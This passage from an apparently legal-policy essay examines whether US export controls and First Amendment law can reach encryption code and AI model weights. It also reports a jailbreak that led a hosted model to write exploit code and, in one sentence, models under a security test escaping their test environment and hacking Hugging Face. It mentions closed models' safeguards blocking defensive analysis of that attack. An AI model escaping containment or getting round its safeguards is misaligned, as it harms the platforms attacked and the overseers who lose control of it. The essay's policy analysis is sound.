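Sellers also have to avoid certain customers. Licence exception ENC doesn't cover embargoed countries, and BIS keeps lists of foreign companies and people who may not receive specified American goods without a licence. Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls* that BIS's restrictions on users and uses can apply to American products even when the control list does not mention them. The Treasury Department separately enforces sanctions against countries, companies and individuals. In September 2025 BIS extended some of its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but it soon suspended the change. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026)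 keeps that suspension in place until January 10, 2027.

BIS's restrictions on recipients don't apply to code that is no longer subject to the EAR, but its publisher must still comply with Treasury sanctions. Those sanctions are more likely to prohibit a paid support contract with a sanctioned bank than the public posting of a library.

### Three programmers today

Suppose an American programmer writes a library that encrypts files with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) and posts the source code on a public website. Because AES is standard cryptography, she does not have to send BIS anything under section 742.15, before or after posting. In 2020 she would have had to send a notification email. Both the source code and the compiled version she offers with it are outside the EAR.

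A second programmer invents a cipher and posts code for it. If he has already described the design in a public paper, the cipher probably falls outside the definition of non-standard cryptography. If he hasn't, he would be prudent to email the code's address to BIS and the Fort Meade coordinator. He doesn't need a reply, and he can then update the code at that address without writing again, but he must send a new notice if he moves it. If he sends a copy of the code instead of its address, he must send another copy each time he changes how the encryption works.

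The third programmer runs a company that sells an AES library to other software firms and keeps its source code secret. The library uses the same cipher as the first programmer's, but the company must file a classification request and answer the technical questionnaire. It can supply customers in favoured countries immediately but must wait 30 days before supplying most others. It doesn't have to file an annual report, because BIS itself has classified the product, or twice-yearly sales reports, which apply to more sensitive items. It must check its customers against the lists of restricted parties. If the company published its source code, as the first programmer did, the EAR would no longer cover that code and the company would have nothing to file for it.

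### Why these duties survived

The remaining duties take publishers little time. The Department of Commerce's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2006) estimates that the encryption paperwork the department collected took 4,507 hours, about what two full-time employees work in a year, with each response taking between five minutes and seven hours. The estimate includes sellers' filings as well as publishers' emails.

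The duties also fall on people the government can identify, at a time when they can still perform them. Publishers must provide information by email when they first post the code, but they don't need permission. Sellers must file before exporting or after the end of the year. Nobody has to trace copies or control what later users do.

The rules for sellers fit this pattern less well. A 30-day wait during which officials can object is close to a requirement for permission, and sales to certain customers are banned outright. The government can enforce these rules because a seller has a product to withhold and usually knows who is buying it. Publication also does not always end the need for a licence, as the treatment of gun files shows. The light duties on published encryption were a policy choice, and export law as written can be stricter.

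A sceptic could reply that the email survived for two decades because it did so little. Companies and civil-liberties groups fought hard against limits on key length but had much less reason to fight a short message that never delayed a release. A duty can last because people can live with it, whether or not it is useful. The 2021 reduction supports the sceptic. BIS's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) described the changes as easing the burden on exporters while still meeting national security aims. Officials evidently thought they could drop most of the notifications without much harm.

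It is less clear what the government did with the emails. The Department of Commerce told the public that collecting encryption information under section 742.15 helped officials review products before sale and streamlined reporting after export. BIS's *Commercial Encryption Items under Commerce Jurisdiction* justified the collection as necessary to carry out the licensing rules, which is nearly circular. Neither statement identifies a threat that a notification revealed or a decision it changed. An intelligence agency would have good reason to keep such uses secret, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that there were none.

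The emails could plausibly have helped the NSA keep track of new encryption. Its analysts would have learned almost nothing from a notice about another AES library, but they might have found an unfamiliar cipher worth studying. The 2021 rule fits this explanation, since BIS kept requiring the emails most likely to report something new. Sellers' filings may be more valuable, because they describe closed products whose source code outsiders can't read. But the NSA also intercepts foreign communications, so it has reasons to exploit a weakness it finds as well as to get it fixed.

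The publisher's email could alert officials to a new cipher, but it gave them no power to delay the release, so the case that the email reduced harm is weak.

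## Does free-speech law protect publishing code and model weights?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging "the freedom of speech". If publishing model weights counts as speech, the amendment limits what American law can require of publishers. The encryption lawsuits of the 1990s did not settle this question, although programmers and campaigners often say they established that "code is speech". The Supreme Court has never ruled on the point, and the most famous opinion has no legal force. Neither of the two appeals court rulings usually cited with it struck down a restriction on publishing code.

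Whom a ruling binds depends on which court made it. A federal trial court's decision binds only the parties. A published appeals court decision also binds the trial courts in its region, called a circuit, but courts elsewhere can disagree. Only the Supreme Court can settle a question nationwide.

### How judges test a restriction

A judge first asks whether the First Amendment covers an activity. If it does, the government can still restrict the activity with a strong enough reason, and how strong depends on the kind of restriction. When a law targets what people say, judges apply strict scrutiny, which requires the law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.

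Judges apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that target something other than speech and restrict speech only incidentally. The usual test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on burning military draft cards. The government must show that the law furthers an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts speech no more than that interest requires.

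Judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that forbid publication in advance or require permission for it. If someone is fined after publishing, the public has at least had a chance to see the work, but an official who refuses a licence, or delays deciding on the application, can prevent the public from ever seeing it.

### The encryption cases

Philip Karn sued the State Department for refusing to let him export code on disk that it allowed in a printed book. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (Richey, 1996), a trial judge in Washington assumed, without deciding, that code is speech and ruled against him. Karn argued that any restriction on pure speech requires strict scrutiny, but Richey held that the test depends on the government's reason for the rule. He applied intermediate scrutiny because officials wanted to stop foreign intelligence targets from hiding their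 messages, regardless of what ideas the code expressed.

Karn also questioned what the ban still achieved, since people abroad could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey refused to consider this because he regarded it as a foreign policy judgment for the president. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the controls had moved to the Commerce Department, so the opinion is weak authority today. But it shows that a judge can treat code as speech and still uphold an export control on it.

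Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the export rules was more successful for a while. He wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as a student at Berkeley, and a paper describing it. The State Department refused permission for both, according to law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). In August 1997 a trial judge held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, but suspended the order while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

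In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the west coast, upheld that decision by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher found that the rules required scientists to get a licence before publishing, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate safeguards. A lawful scheme would have to restrain speech only for a brief, fixed period and allow a quick appeal in which the censor must prove that suppression is needed, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*.

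Fletcher relied on evidence about how cryptographers use source code, and found that they write it for one another, much as mathematicians write equations. She expressed no opinion on compiled object code. The second judge in the majority added that source code also controls computers, and that it has no First Amendment protection in that role. The dissenting judge called source code a building tool.

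In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew Fletcher's opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (Hug, 1999). The rehearing never produced a decision. Rozenshtein writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein, while Judge Cheryl Krause writes in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) that the rehearing was withdrawn as moot. Either way, the opinion is not binding, though judges still cite its reasoning.

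Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing code but might need a licence for an electronic copy. In *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley* (Martin, 2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Chief Judge Martin compared source code to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people can't.

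The code's function mattered only at the next step, intermediate scrutiny, where the government would have to show that the harm it feared was real and that its rule would directly reduce that harm. Richey had required much less of the government. But the Commerce Department had just loosened its rules, so the Sixth Circuit sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. Of these appeals decisions, *Junger* is the most favorable to programmers, and it concerns only source code.

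*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) was about a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs, which Corley had posted online as both source and object code. A federal copyright law banned distributing such tools. As Krause explains, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, treated code differently depending on who or what receives it. In its view, a programmer's commands to a computer are never speech, and what a program conveys to an ordinary user may or may not be. Code that one programmer sends to another is speech, even object code, since some people can understand it.

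The court still ruled against Corley, applying intermediate scrutiny and upholding the ban because the law applied to the program's capacity to make a computer decrypt a disc, not to the information readers could get from the code. The ruling helps legislatures that want to restrict publishing software because of what the software can do.

### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns with a 3D printer. In 2013 it posted plans for a plastic pistol called the Liberator, and the State Department ordered it to remove them under the arms export rules. The company sued in 2015. *Is Code Protected Speech?*, Von Sohsten's post for a University of Richmond law journal, describes the dispute from that point on.

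In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to let the company post the files while the case continued. The majority reasoned that if the court wrongly allowed publication, the files could never be recalled, whereas wrongly forbidding it would harm free speech only temporarily. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech. A dissenting judge objected that invoking national security was not enough to justify a prior restraint. The government settled in 2018, and a State Department spokesman said the Justice Department had advised settling because the government would probably have lost.

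Nobody can recall published model weights either, so the same reasoning could keep a model unpublished through years of litigation, even if the government eventually lost. Delay would hurt a model's developer more than it hurt Defense Distributed, because a frontier model loses much of its value within a year or so.

In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun parts, unless the recipient is a licensed gunmaker. Defense Distributed challenged the law together with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members wanted the files. On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled against them.

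Writing for all three judges, Krause agreed that the First Amendment can cover code. But she held that courts cannot assume it does, because code is inherently functional, and that the amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. She rejected the comparison with music in *Junger* because writing a score cannot by itself make anything happen. She borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach someone how to do it, yet nobody has a First Amendment right to rob one. She also cited decisions that treated aeronautical charts as products, like a compass, even though they are full of information.

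In the Third Circuit, whether free-speech law covers a piece of code now depends on its technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything. The company gave too little detail about any of these in its complaint. It listed file types without explaining which ones could drive a printer, and asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value. Some files were plain texts about gun laws, which the New Jersey statute didn't restrict. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add details, but it had declined.

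The Third Circuit therefore upheld the dismissal of the case without deciding whether files for printing guns are speech. The ruling's main practical effect is that someone who challenges a restriction on code in those three states must now explain in the complaint what the code expresses and to whom, before the government has to justify the restriction.

Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggested that the decision improved technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection by confirming that code can be speech. That seems optimistic, given how the test has worked so far. Two weeks later, a federal trial judge in Florida who was not bound by the ruling adopted the five factors in another case, *CTRLPew v. Chiu*, and denied temporary relief because the pleadings lacked the facts needed to apply them.

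### The petition to the Supreme Court

Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to review the decision in August 2026, in case No. 26-184. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue that the Third Circuit considers function too early. Under *Junger*, courts consider what code does when deciding whether the government can justify restricting it, but under the new test, what code does can end the case before the government has to justify the restriction. The lawyers point out that the Supreme Court treats even threats and incitement as speech, and then asks when the government may punish them.

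In *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., wrote that every circuit to address the issue had agreed that code is speech. The government had conceded that point, so the court didn't have to decide it.

The conflict with *Junger* is real, since Krause rejected its reasoning by name. But this may be an awkward case for resolving it, because the company chose not to explain what its files are. Blackman and Flores reply that more technical detail would not resolve the disagreement over the legal rule. The petition also asks whether the lawsuit should have stayed in Texas, so the justices could take the case without deciding the question about code.

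The Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), shows that New Jersey has since waived its right to respond to the petition. The Court requested a response anyway on September 24, and the state filed its opposition on November 25. By early December the justices had not announced whether they would hear the case. The Court does not normally grant a petition before hearing from the other side, so the request suggests some interest but is only weak evidence about the outcome.

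### Are model weights speech?

None of these cases involved model weights. Rozenshtein argues that distributing weights is generally not speech, because nobody writes them by hand or can read them the way a programmer reads source code. Even an expert learns almost nothing from a list of billions of numbers without running the model or analysing it by computer. Rozenshtein considers weights closer to object code than to source code, because people use them mainly to make a machine do something.

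Rozenshtein also answers the objection that weights are speech because people can learn from them. He quotes Kerr's example of a new kind of padlock. Handing someone the lock is the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the lock speech. Another objection is that weights resemble scientific data, since they are in a sense a compressed description of the model's training text. He replies that hardly anyone uses them that way.

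He allows two exceptions. Someone might publish weights to protest against AI regulation, in which case the government would have to satisfy intermediate scrutiny. A restriction might also violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights. In 2024 he thought the second exception would rarely matter, because most people used hosted models and did not need the weights. The export order that led Anthropic to shut down two hosted models in 2026 weakens that argument.

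Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, reaches the opposite conclusion about language models in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He separates a system's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data that encode an enormous body of human speech. Developers make many choices about what speech to include. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court described curating other people's speech as expressive, even when algorithms do it. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC's, so by this reasoning a model's weights contain a viewpoint.

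Paradis doesn't think it matters that people can't read weights, because they can't read the etchings on a CD either. He concludes that laws aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny, but he doesn't extend this claim to models of protein folding or the game of Go. He also notes that laws concerning national security sometimes survive strict scrutiny.

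The comparison with a CD is unconvincing because a player turns the etchings back into the song that the musician recorded, while a model produces new text that its developer neither wrote nor selected. Paradis acknowledges part of this difference but argues that it isn't decisive under existing doctrine. He quotes a reply by Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, who stress that weights come from an automated process that humans barely understand.

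Paradis's argument about editorial choice is better. A law against models trained on left-wing newspapers would plainly punish a viewpoint, and a court should treat it that way. But a law that restricts a model because it can break into computers has a different purpose, and under the reasoning in *Karn* and *Corley* it would face only intermediate scrutiny even if weights were speech. Paradis would answer that those cases were about instructions, whereas weights are data. It isn't obvious why that should change the result when the government is concerned with what the data enable a computer to do.

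Under the Third Circuit's test, protection would depend heavily on who publishes the weights and why. A company that releases a model for people to run would struggle to show that the weights themselves communicate anything. A researcher who posts a small model's weights so that colleagues can study how it works has a better claim to protection. The claim is stronger still for the papers and source code that often accompany a release, and a licensing rule that covered them would repeat the State Department's mistake with Bernstein's paper.

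EFF, which represented Bernstein, argued in 2026 that restrictions on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the old encryption controls. It was responding to the order on Anthropic's hosted models, and defending people who use AI tools as well as those who publish them. EFF concedes that AI models raise new questions and that cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules that are rational and evenhanded. It also credits the 1990s litigation with helping to establish that "code is speech", which overstates how much of those rulings survives.

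EFF has a stronger argument when it objects to the government singling out one company. The First Amendment forbids officials from punishing a developer for its public positions, whether or not its weights are speech. According to EFF, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic spying, and a court has temporarily blocked the designation. Developers can challenge even a well-drafted duty if officials enforce it as retaliation.

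### How exposed each duty is

The table estimates how well five kinds of duty would withstand a free-speech challenge under each view of model weights. These estimates are inferences from cases about other kinds of files.

| Duty | If weights are not speech | Under intermediate scrutiny | Under strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a licence before publishing | Probably valid | Likely to fail without deadlines, clear criteria and court review | Likely to fail |
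| Do not publish a model with a defined dangerous capability | Valid if the definition is clear | Good chance, with evidence of harm | Uncertain |
| Test before release | Valid | Probably valid | Uncertain |
| Disclose information to the public | Depends on the statement required | Depends on the statement required | Depends on the statement required |
| Report incidents to an agency | Probably valid | Probably valid | Probably valid |

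A requirement to get a licence before publishing, which some bills in Congress would impose, is the most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. If officials could refuse a licence for any reason and take as long as they liked to decide, all of Fletcher's objections would apply. Her opinion no longer counts as precedent, but the need for safeguards comes from older Supreme Court decisions on film censorship that are still good law. A licensing law would be more likely to survive if it listed the grounds for refusal, required a decision within weeks and made the agency prove its case to a judge. Still, a government that wants to keep a model unpublished would do better to persuade the court that weights are not speech, because then none of these requirements would apply.

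A ban on publishing models with a defined capability avoids some of these problems because nobody has to ask permission and the penalty comes after publication. *Corley* is a helpful precedent because the copyright law in that case also restricted software based on what it could make a computer do. But the law must define the capability clearly. New Jersey's law on gun files survived a vagueness challenge because it covered a narrow class of files and depended on a fact that a jury could decide. A general-purpose model "may be used" for almost anything, so the same wording would cover nearly every capable model. A law on weights would need a measurable threshold, such as success on a specified set of hacking tasks.

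The kind of capability also matters. A model that breaks into a computer performs an action, much like the program that unlocked DVDs. But explaining how to grow a dangerous virus means producing text, so a ban on models that can do this looks more like a restriction on content. Such a ban might still survive a court challenge because, as Paradis notes, appeals courts have given governments considerable room to punish people who distribute instructions for making illegal drugs or for contract killing.

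A duty to test is less vulnerable to a free-speech challenge because it governs what developers do before publication and lets them decide whether to publish. A court would probably treat it as an ordinary safety rule that affects speech only incidentally, though a hobbyist who could not afford the tests might have a stronger complaint than a large company. The legal risk rises if a bad result blocks release, but that is also when testing would be most useful. If an official decides whether a result is bad enough to block release, the duty to test becomes a requirement to get a licence before publishing.

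Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring developers to test their models and banning the publication of any model above a capability threshold. Each developer would decide for itself whether its model was over the threshold and face penalties if it published one that was. This would protect the law from some challenges, but the authorities could act only after a release, which nobody can reverse.

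Duties to disclose raise the separate issue of compelled speech. Freedom of speech includes the freedom not to speak, and a statement the government orders a company to make is speech even if the company's weights are not. The dispute between Rozenshtein and Paradis therefore makes little difference here. Courts are lenient when the government requires a business to give customers plain facts about its services. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require lawyers who advertised "no fee" cases to mention that losing clients might owe costs. The Court required only that the rule be reasonably related to preventing deception.

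Courts are less lenient toward laws that make companies disclose opinions or speak on contested subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. By analogy, a developer would be unlikely to overturn a duty to publish its model's size or its scores on named tests, but would have a better case against having to publish its views on which outputs are harmful or biased. A required assessment of catastrophic risk falls in between because it mixes measurements with judgment.

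Incident-reporting duties are the least exposed to a free-speech challenge. They require facts about something that has already happened, developers can report to an agency in confidence, and reporting doesn't delay publication. The notification email for encryption code was slightly riskier because it was due at publication. A duty to report serious incidents would become vulnerable mainly if it were so broad that developers had to pass on what users lawfully said to their models.

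The First Amendment restricts only governments in the United States. Hosting platforms are private companies, so they can refuse to carry a model without raising a First Amendment question. Other countries also protect expression, but many let legislators weigh it more freely against safety. According to Paradis, the European Union's AI Act restricts the dissemination of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and China vets models strictly. A developer challenging either set of rules would have to rely on local law.

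## Can export controls reach published model weights?

American export controls can cover a model's weights while its developer keeps them private, but not once the developer publishes them. The United States has written one export rule specifically about weights, and withdrew it before anyone had to comply. It first enforced export controls on AI models in June 2026, but only on two hosted models.

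### What counts as exporting a model

Under the EAR, sending a controlled item abroad is an export. A company that copies controlled weights from Virginia to a data centre in Ireland has exported them, even though the original files are still in Virginia.

The EAR also treat releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export", to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The rule exists because people can take what they have learned home with them. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa opens a controlled model's weights in a San Francisco office, her employer has made a deemed export to Canada. If exporting the weights to Canada requires a licence, the employer must get one before giving her access. It wouldn't need one if she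 were a permanent resident of the United States.

This assumes that weights count as "technology", which the EAR define as information required to develop, produce or use an item. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that they do. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, and Rozenshtein's earlier work on free speech compared weights to object code. If officials or a court treated weights as object code under export law, the Canadian engineer could work on them without a licence, though her employer might still need one to send them to Toronto.

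Weights that anyone can download fall under the publication exclusion in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), so the EAR do not restrict who can copy them or in which country.

### Control number 4E091

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights to the export control list for the first time. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explained that BIS chose weights over the other parts of a model because architectures and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse engineer, whereas training a new set of weights takes a huge amount of computing.

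The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. BIS used training computation as a rough proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The licence requirement applied to every destination because Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. An exception covered companies based in 18 close allies. When deciding whether to grant a licence, officials would consider the destination, the model's performance and the recipient's security.

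The rule extended to some weights produced abroad. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, it included a new "foreign direct product" rule, which the United States uses to claim authority over foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. BIS also gave American cloud companies guidance on spotting suspicious customers who wanted to train a model large enough to fall under the new control.

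The control exempted open-weight models, however much computation was used to train them. Officials judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. They also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since there would be little reason to steal them. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open-weight models improved.

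Because Poland was not among the 18 allies, a developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to a Polish bank in Warsaw, but not to post them publicly. Few companies would give away a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars just to avoid a licence application, but the rule gave the government no power to stop a company that wanted to publish for other reasons.

Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply. On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. That August Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, came out against export controls on open-weight models, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

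### The Fable and Mythos directive

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

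Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. They had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that required it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. This was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS can use to impose a licence requirement on a single company, privately and with immediate effect. Commerce had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its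 users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described it as making a cyber weapon operable and said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but if the finding is right, the order withheld an ability that people could get from models it didn't cover.

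The government eased the controls in stages. On June 26, a second letter let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 and exempted the foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. On June 30, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic promised in return to look for security problems itself, work on standards for later models and tell officials about malicious use.

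Anthropic had also trained a new classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds the letter cited. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a rule on items that might be diverted to military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Neither ground obviously justifies requiring a licence for an ordinary civilian in an allied country such as Portugal.

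Even if the models were controlled technology, letting someone use them may not be an export, because the user gets only answers, never the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, it added that potential access alone to technology is not a release.

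Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to many questions. The Harvard essay has a good reply. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, but the EAR still don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If laborious extraction doesn't count there, it is hard to see why it should count for a hosted model.

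Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology. An answer could qualify if it gave someone the information needed to build a controlled hacking tool, and Anthropic does release its models' answers to users. But this argument would support a control on particular answers, while the letter required a licence for the models as a whole. To defend that broader requirement, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers.

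In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked this power, although they sometimes pass bills only to remove doubt. The better reading of the current rules is that using a hosted model is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on similar grounds on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

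The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic might have invoked the publication exclusion, because so many people could use Fable. This argument seems weak because Anthropic had let the public use the model but had never given anyone a copy to pass on.

### What a letter could not have done

On June 13, the day after Anthropic's shutdown, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Z.ai advertised that companies anywhere could download the model and run it on their own hardware. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, regard the release as a response to the directive. Z.ai can hardly have prepared a frontier model overnight, so the marketing is more likely than the model itself to have been a response.

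A letter like the one Anthropic received would have been useless against GLM-5.2, because Z.ai is a Chinese company and had already published the weights. It would have done little better against an American developer that had posted Fable's weights on June 9, because everyone who downloaded them before June 12 would have kept their copies. An is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it, so BIS would have had to write to each holder separately, without knowing who they were. The EAR would also have stopped applying to the weights once they were public.

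The dispute's resolution also depended on Anthropic hosting the model. Anthropic put its new classifier between users and the model, and sent blocked requests to an older model. It also kept Fable customers' data for 30 days, which let it study misuse. Neither measure would have applied to people running their own copies.

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the hosting platform. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). A criminal could run the same model with equally little interference.

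Export law fits weights better than hosted access, because someone who receives the weights receives the technology itself. In practice, the government has far more power over hosted access. It had Fable switched off in an evening on a doubtful legal theory, but it could not have recovered a downloaded copy even with a sound one.

### Where controls might still work

Khawam, a former State Department lawyer who advised on export controls, argues that these controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a place where a few identifiable companies control something that everyone else needs, which is not true of downloading.

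The most familiar AI export controls apply to chips. Training a frontier model takes large clusters of advanced chips, and BIS has restricted their sale to China since 2022. These controls may affect which models foreign developers can train and publish in the future, but they have no effect on weights that are already public, except perhaps to make the largest models harder to run.

People disagree about how well the chip controls have worked. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed over three years of tightening restrictions, and suggest the restrictions may have sped this up by pushing Chinese firms to become efficient and self-sufficient. But nobody knows how good the Chinese models would be if their developers could have bought all the chips they wanted. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory of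 Technological Power*, which opposes restrictions on open-weight releases, accepts that export controls can gain time.

Export controls could also cover cloud computing, because a company that can't buy restricted chips may be able to rent them. Cremean describes this as a gap in the current rules that the Remote Access Security Act would close. Cloud companies know who pays them and can stop a training run before there are any weights to publish. They would probably find it harder to recognise a small job, such as fine-tuning a published model to remove its safeguards.

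The government can also act against foreign developers directly. In July 2026 Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were under consideration. The Entity List is one of BIS's lists of restricted recipients, so a listing could make it harder for Moonshot to build its next model. It would restrict what people send to the company, but it would not recall the weights Moonshot had published or restrict downloads from the company. Uren doubts that distillation explains most of the quality of Moonshot's models, citing researchers who think its importance is overstated.

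Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues against applying export controls to open models at all. To keep a model from particular foreigners, its developer would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded it, so the model would no longer be open. Foreign buyers could still get the weights through intermediaries or by theft, as they have with chips. The controls would also do little about Americans who misuse a model, since export law concerns foreigners. MIT ran into the first two problems when it tried to keep PGP downloads inside the United States.

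These objections are strong against a control on downloads but weaker against controls on chips, cloud services or unpublished weights, which require checking far fewer people. The same article proposes that developers assess each model's risks, under independent oversight, and restrict the most dangerous models to vetted researchers. These steps would also have to happen before publication, but they would apply to American and foreign users alike.

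### Controlling weights before publication

Until a developer publishes its weights, the publication exclusion doesn't apply, and BIS can control them like other unpublished technology. BIS could revive an entry like 4E091. Mayer Brown mentions that it could act faster by listing models above a stated technical threshold in a temporary category, 0Y521, while it worked out a permanent rule.

A control of this kind could require a licence to send the weights to a foreign data centre or customer, and it would give developers a legal reason to guard them against theft. It would also restrict the developers' own staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals would lock out most of the engineers. That overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens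 or permanent residents, whom the rule on deemed exports doesn't cover. Even so, Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problems that worry the government.

None of this would stop a developer from publishing the weights, because publication takes them out of the EAR. BIS could send an is-informed letter just before a planned release, on the theory that the weights are still controlled until the upload finishes. The developer would reply that the exclusion allows posting them publicly.

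To close this gap, BIS would have to amend the exclusion so that specified weights stayed under the EAR even after publication. It has done this before for encryption software and files for making guns. It could probably do so again without Congress, because the exclusion is in its own regulations. The January 2025 rule took effect immediately, with public comments to follow. Sanctions law would be a worse tool because the Berman Amendment bars the president from using it to restrict "informational materials", a limit the export control statute does not contain.

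The amendment would have to specify which weights it covered. A threshold based on training computation would be easy to check, but it would miss smaller models with dangerous abilities and include large harmless ones. A threshold based on capability would follow the risk more closely, but someone would have to test each model first. BIS would also need to decide which modified versions to cover. Covering every fine-tuned copy of a listed model would require thousands of hobbyists to get licences, but exempting all of them would let a developer avoid the rule by making a trivial change before publishing.

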